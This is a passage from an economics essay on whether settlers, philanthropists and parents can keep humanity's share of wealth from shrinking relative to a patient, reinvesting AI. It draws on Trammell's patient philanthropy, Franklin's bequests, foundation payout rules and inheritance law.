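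Settlers who always wait for better technology never leave, just as a patient hoarder never spends. But settlers have a reason to stop waiting, because once their technology is so good that further delay would add little speed, they would arrive sooner by leaving right away. Hanson finds that the colonists who eventually dominate the frontier would have left home only after local growth slowed. He suggests that our descendants, if they had the same preferences, would stay in the solar system until economic growth slowed.

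Living people often can't wait that long. Musk's award vests only if he is still working for SpaceX when the colony reaches a million inhabitants, and he was born in 1971. Dawn's *SpaceX to give out bonus when 1m humans settle on Mars* reports that most experts think such a colony is at least decades away. The contract therefore gives him nothing for making it certain that somebody will settle Mars in 2200.

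A better reason to hurry is that an asteroid or a war could wipe out humanity while everyone is on Earth. Fortune (2026) quotes the SpaceX filing as saying the company doesn't want humans "to have the same fate as dinosaurs". If a city on Mars reduced the yearly chance of losing everything by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth roughly 0.1% of human wealth a year, even if it never made a profit. The retained fraction doesn't include this benefit because it measures only the city's market value.

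Whether settlement would make humanity safer is disputed. In an essay for Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres argues from evolutionary biology and international relations that colonising space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this Hobbesian picture of space largely flawed, and warns that such scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing there. Either way, a Mars city would offer little protection against the loss of Earth until it could survive without its supplies.

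## Philanthropy and lasting institutions

People who want a city on Mars have to save first and spend later. Philanthropists also choose between saving and spending, and a few have made plans that run for centuries. The cost of a gift to humans as a group depends on when somebody spends the money and on the kind of gift, because "giving" can refer to very different transactions.

Suppose a donor has $1,000. If she sends it to a farmer in Malawi, it is a transfer, which uses up nothing by itself. If she pays for malaria drugs, the drugs are gone within a year or so. If she adds the money to an endowment, a fund that an institution invests in order to spend part of it each year, humans still own all of it the next morning. (Some tax theorists would count all three as her consumption, which makes no difference here.)

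Spending $1,000 on the drugs may save a child's life, and most people would think that better than adding the money to an endowment. But the retained fraction includes only usable wealth, so it leaves out this benefit.

Money given to an endowment is not used up until the endowment spends it. If the endowment spends a fraction $p$ of its capital each year, and its grants retain a fraction $\rho$ of their cost, it uses up a fraction $p(1-\rho)$ of its capital a year. With a 5% payout and the retained fraction of 0.3 assumed for giving in the earlier hypothetical budget, that is 3.5%. Spending all the capital on the same causes at once would use up 70% of it.

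### Trammell's case for waiting

Philip Trammell argued for waiting, a strategy he calls patient philanthropy, long before he and Patel wrote about automation. He explains it in an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...*. The wait he proposes may be longer than a human lifetime.

The argument starts from other people's impatience. Suppose an ordinary investor will be richer next year, so it will take $1.05 then to benefit her as much as $1 does today. If she cared equally about both years, a 5% return would be enough to make her save. Because she cares more about this year, the market return has to be higher, say 7%. A donor who cares equally about both years can then earn 7% while the cost of doing the same amount of good rises by only 5%.

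If $r$ is the return, $k$ the rate at which doing good gets more expensive, and $\delta$ the market's impatience, then

$$\frac{\text{good done by giving in year } t}{\text{good done by giving now}} = e^{(r-k)t} = e^{\delta t}$$

Two percentage points of impatience multiply the good by about 7 over a century and by about 55 over two.

Trammell illustrates this with land. A hundred-year lease costs roughly 90% as much as owning the land outright. Someone who buys a field and sells such a lease has therefore paid about a tenth of the field's price to control it after the lease ends.

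Trammell also gives an example that sounds absurd. If incomes grow by 2% a year and a fund by 4.4%, then in 279 years investors will be about 250 times richer and the fund about 165,000 times larger. On his utilitarian assumptions, giving the fund to those investors would then do more good than giving the original money to the world's poorest people today. He doesn't recommend doing this. The example puts an upper limit on how long a donor would have to wait, since the future will probably offer better uses for the money.

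In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) concludes that patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. But he told interviewers that this opportunity might not last, because it would disappear once patient owners held nearly everything. A patient AI could be one of those owners.

### How fast a patient donor spends

Being patient doesn't necessarily mean spending nothing. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, uses a standard formula for the fraction of a fund that its owner should spend each year:

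$$\alpha = r\left(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)+\frac{\delta}{\gamma}$$

Here $\delta$ is the owner's own impatience, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as total spending rises.

A perfectly patient donor has $\delta = 0$. If $\gamma$ is 1, doubling her spending halves the value of the next dollar, and the formula gives a spending rate of zero. Like the miser, she has no best plan because waiting always looks better. If $\gamma$ is 2, doubling her spending cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter. She then spends half of her return each year, which is 2.5% of the fund at a 5% return and 10% at a 20% return.

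A donor who wants to help people in every generation has reason to spread her spending over time, because the first dollars spent on each generation do the most good. An AI that valued its hundredth star as much as its first would have no such reason, so its wealth could grow faster than hers even if she were exactly as patient.

A patient donor should wait longer to spend when less patient donors fund the same cause. Suppose impatient donors hold 99% of the money for a cause and spend 5% of their funds each year, whatever anyone else does. A patient donor holds the other 1%, and would spend 1% a year if she were the only funder. In Trammell's model, her best plan is to spend nothing for about 120 years. By then she holds 80% of the remaining money, and she starts to spend because the impatient donors' spending has fallen to the level she would choose. A patient AI would gain on humans in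 the same way, by reinvesting while they spend, and a charity can use the same strategy.

### What could go wrong while the money grows

The cost of doing good may rise faster than investments grow, because the poorest people are escaping poverty and other donors are taking the best opportunities. Trammell wasn't convinced that costs were rising this fast even in global health. One recommended malaria charity had saved lives at an estimated $3,400 each, and a charity recommended later did so for about $2,000.

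Trammell also gave a more general reply in a forum discussion. He argued that costs may grow faster than returns for a while, but not forever, because a donor could always give money to ordinary investors instead. This works for a donor who wants to increase welfare wherever it is cheapest, but not for one who cares about malaria in particular, since there may be no malaria left to fight by the time her fund has grown.

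Others say that recruiting more donors earns a higher return than any stock market. Trammell agrees that recruiting can count as investment if the recruits also save. But he points out that investors pay for new factories, while fundraisers mostly divert money that people would have used for something else, which is only a transfer for humans as a group. He is wary of "just calling everything investment", including schools and research, without checking that the return is higher than the market's.

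Governments can also seize a fund, or its trustees' goals can change. Trammell put the combined risk at half a percent a year, based on what he called a cursory look at institutions from the past thousand years. That implies an average life of about 200 years. This risk lowers the value of waiting, as impatience does. If the market's impatience is 2% a year, the risk cuts the expected gain from waiting two centuries from 55 times to 20 times, and a risk above 2% would make waiting worse than giving now. Half a percent may be too low, because institutions that collapse early leave fewer records.

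Islamic charitable endowments, known as waqfs, are an example of how patient giving can accumulate great wealth and later lose it. According to Trammell, they came to own between 10% and 30% of the economies of Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and Persia, but many eventually had their property expropriated.

These dangers matter more to the donor than to humans as a group. When a government takes over an endowment, other people get the money, and when trustees depart from a dead founder's wishes, they follow those of living people instead. Human wealth falls only if the people who now control the money use it up faster than it would otherwise have been used.

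Transformative AI complicates the decision of when to give. In the 2020 interview, Trammell accepted that a high enough chance of it within a decade would justify spending a lot now, while donors could still affect how it went. Yet Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a lasting share of an automated world to start accumulating capital as early as possible. A donor can follow both pieces of advice, but only by splitting the money between them.

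### The 5% rule

American law requires private foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, which limits how patiently they can invest. Charitable trusts generally have more freedom. Trammell suggests a rationale for the 5% figure. If capital earns 7% and the economy grows by 2%, a foundation that spends 5% grows at the same rate as the economy.

Trammell and Patel expect the 5% minimum payout rule to become "close to meaningless" under full automation, because returns will be so much higher. They add that foundations can already avoid much of it. A foundation can, for example, pay its 5% into a donor-advised fund, an account that has no minimum payout and lets the donor recommend grants later.

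A foundation that pays out the legal minimum of 5% a year would still grow quickly if returns were high. With a 20% return, it would grow by 15% a year and gain five points a year on owners who used up half of their returns. But if its grants left no usable wealth behind, it would lose five points a year to an AI that earned the same return and spent nothing. Its wealth relative to the AI's would halve every 14 years, whether the return was 7% or 70%.

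The spending minimum also harms patient donors more than it seems to. In Trammell's model, a small patient donor among impatient ones would give up almost all of his money to escape a minimum, even if it were no higher than the rate he would choose as the only funder. His money does the most good in the distant future, after the others have spent most of theirs, but the minimum makes him spend it while they are still spending.

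The opposite worry is that patient funds will grow too large. Trammell quotes a 1961 newspaper report on the American government's fight against trusts designed to earn compound interest for 500 years. Critics feared that such trusts would ultimately "amount to all the total value of the world".

### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin made the best-known attempt at patient philanthropy. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. According to HistoryNet, the cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to married men under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship and wanted to start a business. After a century, each city could spend about three quarters of its fund on public works and lend the rest for another hundred years.

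At 5% a year, money grows 131-fold in a century, so Franklin expected each £1,000 to become £131,000. According to My Modern Met, he forecast more than £4 million by the end of the second century.

Philadelphia's fund had reached $172,350 by 1907, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*. The original £1,000 was worth about $4,400, so it had grown by a little over 3% a year. The city gave $133,076 to the Franklin Institute, a science museum. The remaining $39,274 grew to about $2 million by 1990, close to 5% a year before inflation. Philadelphia therefore fell behind Franklin's forecast mostly in the first century.

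As apprenticeships died out, the kind of borrowers Franklin wanted became hard to find. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* also lists defaults, incomplete records and graft among the fund's problems. Some of the fund's losses were not losses to humanity. If a young printer bought a press with a loan he never repaid, Philadelphia still had the press.

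Boston's fund did better, reaching about $4.5 million according to *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990). Its managers had also changed its purpose. Franklin had intended the loans for craftsmen, but Mental Floss reports that over 7,000 medical students received them between 1960 and 1990.

Franklin's will put no restrictions on how people could use the money after 200 years. In 1990, Philadelphia planned to spend its share, about $520,000, on attracting tourists, but after a public outcry, a panel recommended education in trades and applied science instead. Most of the money from both funds went to the two states, though The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story* records a second gift of $850,000 to the museum.

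### A foundation that closes and a university that doesn't

Bill Gates has chosen the opposite plan. In May 2025, he announced that the Gates Foundation would spend more than $200 billion over two decades, much of it on global health, and close permanently at the end of 2045. Its endowment was then about $77 billion, and he intends to add nearly all of his fortune.

Suppose a simpler fund earns 7% a year and spends the same sum every year until it closes with nothing left after twenty years. It spends 9.4% of its capital in the first year and all that remains in the last. An AI that started with the same capital, earned the same return and spent nothing would by then have nearly four times its starting capital. Spending the fund on vaccinating children can still be justified, because those who would have died without vaccines could not have benefited from a fund that waited for better returns.

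Harvard, which intends to last for ever, had an endowment of $56.9 billion in June 2025. Over the previous year the endowment earned 11.9% and paid about $2.5 billion towards the university's budget. The payment was 4.7% of the endowment's value at the start of the year, even though the 5% rule doesn't apply to universities. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns from 1980 to 2010, and that the bigger ones did better.

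Large endowments also attract taxes. In 2025, Congress raised the top federal tax rate on the investment income of rich universities from 1.4% to 8%. If a university earned 7% and all of it were taxable, the 8% tax would cost it 0.56% of its capital a year, slightly more than Trammell's entire allowance for expropriation and changing values.

In *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974), the Yale economist James Tobin gave universities their best-known spending rule. He called trustees "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present" and argued that, to be fair to every generation, they should spend only what the endowment can support forever, allowing for inflation. If a university's costs rise faster than other prices, the trustees have to reinvest more to keep up.

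Tobin's trustees have no impatience, yet they spend their whole real return. In Trammell's formula, they are the extreme case in which $\gamma$ is very large, because they want the university to do as much for one generation as for any other. Their wealth stays constant while a patient AI's grows at the full rate of return. At a 5% return, the AI doubles its wealth relative to theirs every 14 years, and at 20% it does so every three and a half. Trustees who follow this rule would keep the university running, but it would lose almost all of its share of the world's wealth.

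Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, doubted that fairness between generations justified large endowments. In *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (1990), he pointed out that future students will probably be richer than present ones, so saving for them transfers money from a poorer generation to a richer one. He found it more plausible that an endowment protects a university's reputation and independence through bad years, or passes on values that the present generation prizes. But universities didn't seem to save or invest in ways that suited these purposes, so perhaps trustees and administrators just like having a large endowment.

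Hansmann didn't consider competition with a patient AI, which would be another reason to save. Future students could be much richer than today's while humanity owned very little of the universe. A university may not be the right body to prevent this, however.

### A charity that owns AI shares

Unlike all of these, the OpenAI Foundation holds most of its wealth in shares of an AI company. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and left the nonprofit in control (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* put the foundation's stake at about 26%, then worth $130 billion. The company's valuation has risen since, so the stake may now be worth more, unless new shares have diluted it heavily.

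The grants are still small by comparison. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports a $40.5 million round of grants, or 0.03% of the October value. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*, which compiles information from other sites, records a pledge of at least $1 billion over "the next year". That would be about 0.8% of the October value, and a 5% payout would be $6.5 billion. Most of the wealth is held in shares, so the foundation would have to sell some, borrow or receive dividends to give away much more.

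A charity like this is well placed to keep up with AI systems that hold their own property. If AI companies earn most of the world's returns, it will share in them. It will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. But almost everything it owns depends on one company, and OpenAI could go bankrupt even if AI transforms the world.

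The table compares the spending plans under the assumption that each fund receives no new gifts, buys only things that leave no usable wealth behind, and earns the same return as a rival that spends nothing.

| Fund | Spending each year | Wealth relative to the rival after 20 years, from 100% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, if $1 billion of every $130 billion | 0.8% | 86% |
| Harvard, at its 2025 rate | 4.7% | 39% |
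| US private foundation at the legal minimum | 5% | 37% |
| Tobin's trustees, if the return is 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Gates Foundation | Rises to 100% | 0% |

The OpenAI Foundation comes out best only if its wealth counts as human wealth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, it keeps decision-making authority over the business. On paper, that gives it more control than most shareholders have. Some leaders of other charities are unconvinced. One asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Altman is OpenAI's chief executive.

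Even if the suspicion were right, humans would still control the wealth, though fewer of them and with less public accountability. But if the company's AI systems came to make its important decisions and the foundation's board could no longer reverse them, the foundation would own the wealth without controlling it.

### When the founder's purpose is gone

The third entry in Christiano's list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail is that humans may rely on institutions that pursue their own agendas. People can check an endowment's return every year, but it is much harder to check whether the research it paid for helped anyone. An institution can therefore end up pursuing returns because its managers get credit for them.

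An institution can have an agenda of this kind even if none of its members does. Each trustee might prefer to spend more on students but know that the others will judge her by the size of the fund. The wealth is still flexible because the trustees could agree to spend more tomorrow. It is like an ancestral farm that a family could sell but refuses to.

When an endowment drifts from its founder's wishes, that may show that living people are in control of it. Franklin's fund for craftsmen ended up helping medical students, but it was still human wealth. For humans as a group, an endowment counts as flexible influence as long as living people can redirect it towards what they now want.

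Donors often try to prevent that. ScotsCare, a charity founded centuries ago for poor Scots in London, may now have more money than it can spend on them. British and American courts can usually approve a new purpose when the original becomes impossible or useless. A fund that needs a court's permission is less flexible than cash, so its value to humans as a group should be discounted for the cost of getting permission and the chance of refusal.

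Trammell recognises that a founder who is certain of her values should write them into the charter and make it easy to sue trustees who stray from them, but one who expects later generations to know better has to leave them free to change course, at the risk that they will use that freedom to benefit themselves. He mentions a proposal by the philosopher Will MacAskill for a committee that replaces one member every few years, so that no single successor inherits the whole fund. This could slow the drift away from the founder's values while still letting people change their minds.

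AI could remove the need for such compromises. Trammell speculates that it might let institutions keep their original values for a very long time. Suppose a founder leaves her fortune to an AI trustee with orders to grow the fund forever and spend the proceeds on performances of her favourite opera. The trustee never tires of this purpose, and no court can amend the deed. After three centuries, the fund owns a tenth of the world, though nobody alive enjoys the opera. Although a human chose the fund's purpose, living people have no more say over that tenth than they would if an unaligned AI owned it.

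## Providing for children and descendants

Most parents want to leave their children secure. They pay for food, lessons and doctors, save money, and hope their children will look after what they inherit. How much of this money remains as human wealth depends partly on whether the children can earn a living.

### Children as durable goods

Gary Becker (1960), in *An Economic Analysis of Fertility*, treated children as economic goods. (A different Becker proved that the most patient household ends up owning all the capital.) Children give most parents satisfaction, which makes them a consumption good in economists' terms. Some children also earn money for their parents, which makes them a production good too. Because the costs and earnings are spread over many years, he classed children as durables, along with cars, houses and machinery. He admitted that this might seem "strained, artificial,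 and perhaps even immoral".

His test compares present values:

$$\text{net cost} = PV(\text{outlays} + \text{parents' time}) - PV(\text{money returned} + \text{child's services})$$

A child is a producer durable if it brings in more than it costs, and a consumer durable if it costs more than it brings in, in which case the parents must be getting satisfaction in return. Becker thought American children might have been producer durables on average in the mid-nineteenth century. But even in 1850, the typical family had fewer children than it could have had, which suggests one more child would have cost more than it brought in.

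Becker also looked at records from American slavery, where owners did treat people as producer goods. Raising an enslaved boy to eighteen cost more than his work brought in during those years. Owners profited only because they could then sell him, whereas a free person of eighteen can keep his earnings.

Whether children pay their parents back matters a great deal to the parents' finances but not to the human share of wealth, which is the same whether parents or children hold the money. Suppose a daughter costs her parents $300,000 and never sends them any money, which makes her a consumer durable by Becker's test. If she saves part of her wages and those savings have a present value of $400,000, raising her still makes humans as a group $100,000 richer.

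Becker expected richer parents to have slightly more children and to spend much more on each. He called the more expensive children "higher quality", though he didn't mean morally better. He had seen the same pattern in cars, where a 10% rise in income increased spending by about 20% but the number of cars by only about 3%. Parents in Malthus's day had few ways to spend more on a child because schooling and medicine were rudimentary (Heckman 2020, lecture slides on Becker's work), but a rich parent today can spend almost without limit.

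### Why people leave money behind

A parent may care about how well her heirs live. Suppose she has wealth $W$, puts aside $b$ for an heir and consumes the rest. The money grows by a factor $R$ before the heir receives it, and the heir will also have $h$ of his own. If she gives his welfare a weight $a$ relative to her own, and utility is logarithmic, she maximises

$$\ln(W-b) + a\ln(h+Rb), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad b = \frac{aW-h/R}{1+a}$$

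or zero if that is negative. With wealth of 100 and a weight of one half, she puts aside 20 if the heir will have 40 of his own and money doubles in the meantime. If money quadruples instead, she puts aside about 27, because his future income is worth less today. If money doubles but he will have 100 of his own, she leaves him nothing. The economist Allan Drazen studied the same threshold in a more general model, and found that what matters is how heavily people discount their heirs' welfare compared with the market interest rate.

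Another parent may enjoy giving itself, a motive the economist James Andreoni called "warm glow". Her pleasure depends on the size of the gift, so $h$ drops out of the formula. She sets aside a third of her wealth, or 33, regardless of the return or her heir's wealth.

People also leave money because they die before they can spend it. Suppose a retired man with 100 spends the same sum each year, planning for the money to last thirty years, but dies after ten. He leaves 81 if the return is 5% and 98 if it is 20%. His heirs get more at 20%, but they fall further behind a patient AI. An AI that started with 100 and spent nothing would have 163 after ten years at 5% and 619 at 20%.

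| Reason for leaving money | If returns rise | If the heirs are already rich |
|---|---|---|
| Care for the heirs' welfare | The parent puts aside more | The parent leaves less, or nothing |
| Pleasure in giving | The parent puts aside the same, and the heirs receive more | No change |
| Death before the money runs out | The heirs receive more, but less relative to a patient AI | No change |

Full automation would make the first two parents behave alike. If machines do all the work and the heir has no other wealth, $h$ is zero, so a parent who cares about his welfare also puts aside a third of her wealth. She saves more than she would for an heir who could earn a good salary. But a generous basic income would raise $h$ again and give her less reason to save.

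Today young people save out of their wages and retire on the proceeds. Trammell and Patel point out that young people could no longer build wealth this way, so parents would also have to give them much more of their money while still alive. Otherwise, someone could be poor for most of her life and then enormously rich for its last two or three decades, especially if people live longer.

### How much do people leave on purpose?

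*To Leave or Not To Leave* (Kopczuk and Lupton, 2005) uses a survey of retired, single Americans in their seventies and older. Michael Hurd had earlier assumed that only people with children want to leave a bequest, and found that this wish hardly affected their spending. Kopczuk and Lupton got the same result when they made the same assumption. They then dropped it and compared people with similar wealth, income and life expectancy, using the spending data to infer who was spending less in order to leave a bequest.

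About three quarters of the sample seemed to want to leave a bequest, including 63% of those without children. On average, this wish reduced their spending by about a quarter. The estimates imply that these people would spend $22 of every $100 they owned, leave $41 on purpose, and leave $37 only because they died before spending it.

"On purpose" may be too strong, because Kopczuk and Lupton acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wish to leave money from a wish to own it. The high figure for childless people suggests that some of them simply liked having wealth. Evidence that people save out of care for their heirs is weak. Parents whose children were worse off seemed more likely to want to leave a bequest, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a sharper test that Kopczuk and Lupton cite, Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff found that parents didn't cut their gifts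 when a child's long-run income rose, whereas caring parents in the model above would have.

Roughly two thirds of the people in the survey had less than $100,000, so the survey is weak evidence about the families who own most of the world's capital. But the desire to leave money had the largest effect on spending among the richest third, which is mildly encouraging for the human share.

The $37 that people leave by accident is less dependable. Better annuities would let them spend it without fear of outliving their money. Trammell and Patel cite the same research, in its published version, as a reason to tax large inheritances, because taxing money that people never meant to leave discourages little saving. They would also subsidise small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. By themselves, both policies only move wealth between humans.

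### When schooling stops paying

Schooling can be a good investment while employers pay for skills. If an outlay $K$ raises a graduate's wages by $g$ a year for $T$ years, the fraction retained is

$$\rho = \frac{g}{K}\cdot\frac{1-(1+r)^{-T}}{r}$$

Suppose that university costs a student 100, including the wages she gives up, and raises her pay by 10 a year for 45 years. If the market returns 10%, the present value of the extra pay is almost 100. If the market returns 20%, it is only 50, even if she is certain to keep her job. Money spent on younger children retains less of its value because they take longer to start earning. If the same 100 is spent ten years before the first pay cheque, the present value of the extra pay is 38 at a 10% return and 8 at 20%.

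If machines then do her job so cheaply that her degree adds nothing to her pay, $g$ is zero and so is the retained fraction. She may still love what she learned, and her parents may be just as proud, but their spending on school fees would have been entirely consumption, which is how the national accounts already record it.

The same goes for medicine. An operation that returns a bricklayer to work pays for part of itself, but once bricklayers earn nothing, it only makes his life better or longer. People would still have excellent reasons to pay for such operations. They may always want more years of life, and if so, spending on health could keep growing with wealth long after everyone had enough food and furniture.

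In the earlier hypothetical budget, humans spent 1% of their wealth a year on heirs and used up only a tenth of that. If half of the money goes to schooling that retains none of its value and half to trusts that retain all of it, humans use up half of the money rather than a tenth. The AI then reaches parity after about 200 years rather than 242.

Teaching children thrift could still make them richer. Suppose a good upbringing persuades an heiress to consume 3% of her fortune each year instead of 4%. After fifty years, she will have about 1.65 times as much as she would have otherwise. Thrift is more valuable in this example because automation has made job skills worthless, leaving the heiress no wages to fall back on.

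### Would people still pay for human work?

Parents who pay for music lessons might object that audiences will always want human musicians. Trammell takes this possibility seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning a person has to provide them for buyers to get what they want. A concert by human musicians is one example, even if a robot could play every note perfectly.

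He shows that even a mild taste for such things could keep labour's share of income high. Suppose that people get utility from machine-made goods $K$ and human work $L$ as follows:

$$u = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

Human work can never add more than 1 to utility, while machines can add 10. But if $L$ stays at 1 while $K$ grows, each extra machine-made good becomes less valuable and its price falls. People spend about 9% of their money on human work, such as concerts, when $K$ is 1, and about 52% when $K$ is 5. When $K$ is 10, they have nearly all the machine-made goods they want and spend about 99% on human work.

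Trammell doubts that this will happen, mainly because inventors keep finding new things to sell. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same equation to predict that people would eventually spend all their money on songs, since nobody needs unlimited horses, cheese and yurts. Instead, people came to want new goods such as cars and smartphones. No rival can copy the famous identity of Coca-Cola's original drink, but its share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today as other drinks multiplied.

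Human performances also take time, so if machines offer something far more absorbing, people who spend an evening at a human concert give up a lot even when the ticket is free. People may also keep paying for land, longer lives or an advantage over their rivals, none of which needs human workers.

Trammell grants that he could be wrong, and the historical argument has a gap. Past inventions widened the range of goods while people still had to make them, so the Mongolian example can't show how much buyers will value the fact that a person made something once human workers have nothing else to sell. But even if he is wrong about labour's share, a few famous entertainers could earn most of the wages. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up only 1.1% of American GDP. Most parents who paid for lessons in the hope of raising a star would lose their money.

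Labour's share of income is also an imperfect measure of whether schooling is a good investment. Trammell thinks wages might rise in absolute terms even while they become a tiny part of total income. Schooling could then still raise a graduate's pay, turning some of the money spent on it into wealth she could use. But it would have to raise her pay by a lot to match the returns from investing in robots.

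### More heirs, same fortune

Dividing an inheritance doesn't reduce the total. Suppose a family of four owns $10 million, the fortune grows by 5% a year, and the family grows by 2% a year. If nobody spends anything, after a century 29 relatives have about $1.3 billion between them. Each has around $45 million, compared with $2.5 million at the start. An AI that began with $10 million and also earned 5% would have the same total, so the family would have kept its share.

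Having children therefore uses up only what it costs to raise them and what they later spend. Suppose that each relative, whether child or adult, costs $25,000 a year. The family spends $100,000 in the first year, and the total grows as the family does. If $C$ is first-year spending, $n$ is the family's growth rate and $q$ is the growth of spending per person, then

$$PV \approx \frac{C}{r-n-q}$$

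With $q$ at zero, the family's spending has a present value of about $3.3 million, a third of its fortune, so the family ends up with two thirds of its original share. It would have kept 80% if it had stayed at four people, so the extra descendants cause a one-time loss of 13 percentage points. But if each person's spending also grew by 2% a year, total spending would grow as fast as the fortune, and the family's share would shrink forever.

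Parents may also have more children when returns rise. Barro and Becker (1989), in *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth*, model parents who care about their children and choose how many to have, how much to consume and how much to leave them. In a related model, from *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, higher interest rates raise the birth rate but don't make consumption grow faster from one generation to the next. Families in that model use the higher returns to support more descendants.

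Trammell mentions that people might not do this in practice, because raising a child takes time and is only about as enjoyable as it ever was, while other ways to spend time keep improving. That may be why subsidies for parents seem to make so little difference to birth rates.

Trammell and Patel think that people with many children would come to dominate the future only if governments permanently capped inequality. Today an extra child eventually earns wages, but under full automation she would earn none and would only have a claim on the family's existing fortune. With a cap, each additional descendant would be entitled to at least some minimum income, however little the parents left.

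Dividing a fortune can still reduce the total indirectly. If large fortunes earn higher returns than small ones, 29 separate accounts will grow more slowly than one family fund. Some heirs may also receive too little to want to keep saving. A shared fund avoids both problems if the relatives can agree not to spend it.

### Heirs who squander

Suppose each generation's heir has a one-in-ten chance of spending everything. A fortune then has a 35% chance of surviving ten generations, or about 300 years. Across many families, this has the same effect as consuming about 0.35% of human wealth a year.

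In the past, the children of a spendthrift could rebuild the family's wealth by working. Trammell and Patel think this would become essentially impossible once nearly all income came from capital. They expect families to respond with stronger legal commitments, including trusts that stop heirs from spending the money quickly.

Lawmakers have long been wary of letting the dead control property. Landowners once used the fee tail to keep an estate in the family by preventing each heir from selling it outright. Most Western countries abolished it one or two centuries ago. The traditional English rule against perpetuities limits trusts by requiring that any future right to the property take effect, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the trust began. If that person is a newborn who lives to ninety, the founder's conditions can last for 111 years.

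Some places have relaxed the rule. England now allows a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts, and South Dakota abolished its rule in 1983. Where a limit remains, it puts human families at a disadvantage against an AI that holds its wealth through a company, because a company can last indefinitely. A family can form a company too, but the company's shareholders can usually vote to sell everything, which the trust was supposed to prevent.

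Perpetual trusts would protect only families that already had assets to put in them. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might also have to set a *maximum* rate of spending, so that poorer people couldn't use up the assets that they and their descendants would always need. Americans already accept a mild version of this, since they can't withdraw their Social Security while they are young. A spending limit would severely restrict anyone with an urgent use for the money.

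An heir's AI adviser might restrain him instead, but only if it was willing to refuse him. In the comments under the strategy-stealing post, Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that works out what the user really wants and plans for that. Christiano replied that he had in mind what people would want on reflection. An adviser following that standard could refuse to buy the yacht if the heir would regret it, but should buy it if he would still want it after thinking carefully.

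### Children with other ideas

Even thrifty heirs can use their inheritance for things its founder would have hated. As Christiano pointed out, people can't choose the values of the next generation. If four fifths of each generation's heirs keep the founder's values and nobody returns to them later, only about a third of the fortune will serve those values after five generations. People in other families may adopt her ideas, but she can't count on it.

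If the founder wanted her descendants to spread a particular religion, she has lost two thirds of her investment, but she may have lost nothing if she wanted them to live well by their own standards. Many parents want both to some degree, and would be disturbed by a child who agreed with them about everything.

A change in patience affects the human share of wealth more than a change in religion or politics does. A thrifty mother can raise a son who consumes 10% of his wealth a year, while an AI with stable aims can keep its saving rate constant for centuries.

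## Do expansive human ends close the gap with patient AI?

Settlers, donors and parents all want things that take wealth to achieve. If enough people are like them, the pessimistic argument about patient AI may overestimate how much humans use up. The hopeful reply goes like this:

1. Much human wealth will serve expansive ends.
2. People who pursue these ends keep most of what they spend on them in a usable form.
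3. AI systems don't keep much more of what they spend than humans do.
4. So the consumption gap is small, and humans lose their share of wealth slowly or not at all.

Even if humans put much of their spending into expansive ends and keep most of what they put in, they can retain less than half of the total. For example, if they put in 70% and keep 70% of that, they retain only 49%. Under the earlier hypothetical budget, they retained slightly more, which delayed parity from 115 years to 242 but did not close the gap.

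The claim about AI could narrow the gap more. If the AI in that example consumed 1% of its wealth a year instead of nothing, parity would be about 510 years away. If it consumed the same fraction as humans, there would be no gap, even if no human had an expansive end. The two claims about humans could close the gap on their own only if they held almost without exception.

### Who holds the expansive ends?

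Most people don't want a city on Mars enough to pay for one. Suppose that people with expansive ends own only 5% of human wealth and use up 0.5% of their wealth a year, while everyone else uses up 4%. The average rate starts at about 3.8% and falls as the savers' share of human wealth grows, so the 120 years to parity implied by a constant 3.8% is misleading. The table shows what happens if the AI uses up nothing.

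| Year | Humans with expansive ends | All other humans | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 94.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 52.4% | 30.1% | 17.5% |
| 200 | 63.8% | 1.1% | 35.1% |
| 320 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Humans and AI reach parity after 320 years, 200 years later than the average suggests, because of a small group of human savers. By year 200, however, that group's heirs own nearly all human wealth, just as they would if the savers were a few people who loved wealth for its own sake.

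Whether this matters depends partly on what the savers want. In 2013, Christiano argued that natural selection favours patience, so the people who care today about what happens in a thousand years will have the most influence then. He expected this to turn out well, because he thought humanity's long-term values were only modestly worse than his own.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, disputes every step of this argument. His model uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

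$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Here $x_i$ is a group's share of the population, $f_i$ is the rate at which the group spreads, and $\bar f$ is the average rate. A group gains share whenever it spreads faster than average. If we replace $f_i$ with the growth rate of an owner's wealth, $r - c_i$, we get the earlier formula for shares of wealth, extended to any number of owners.

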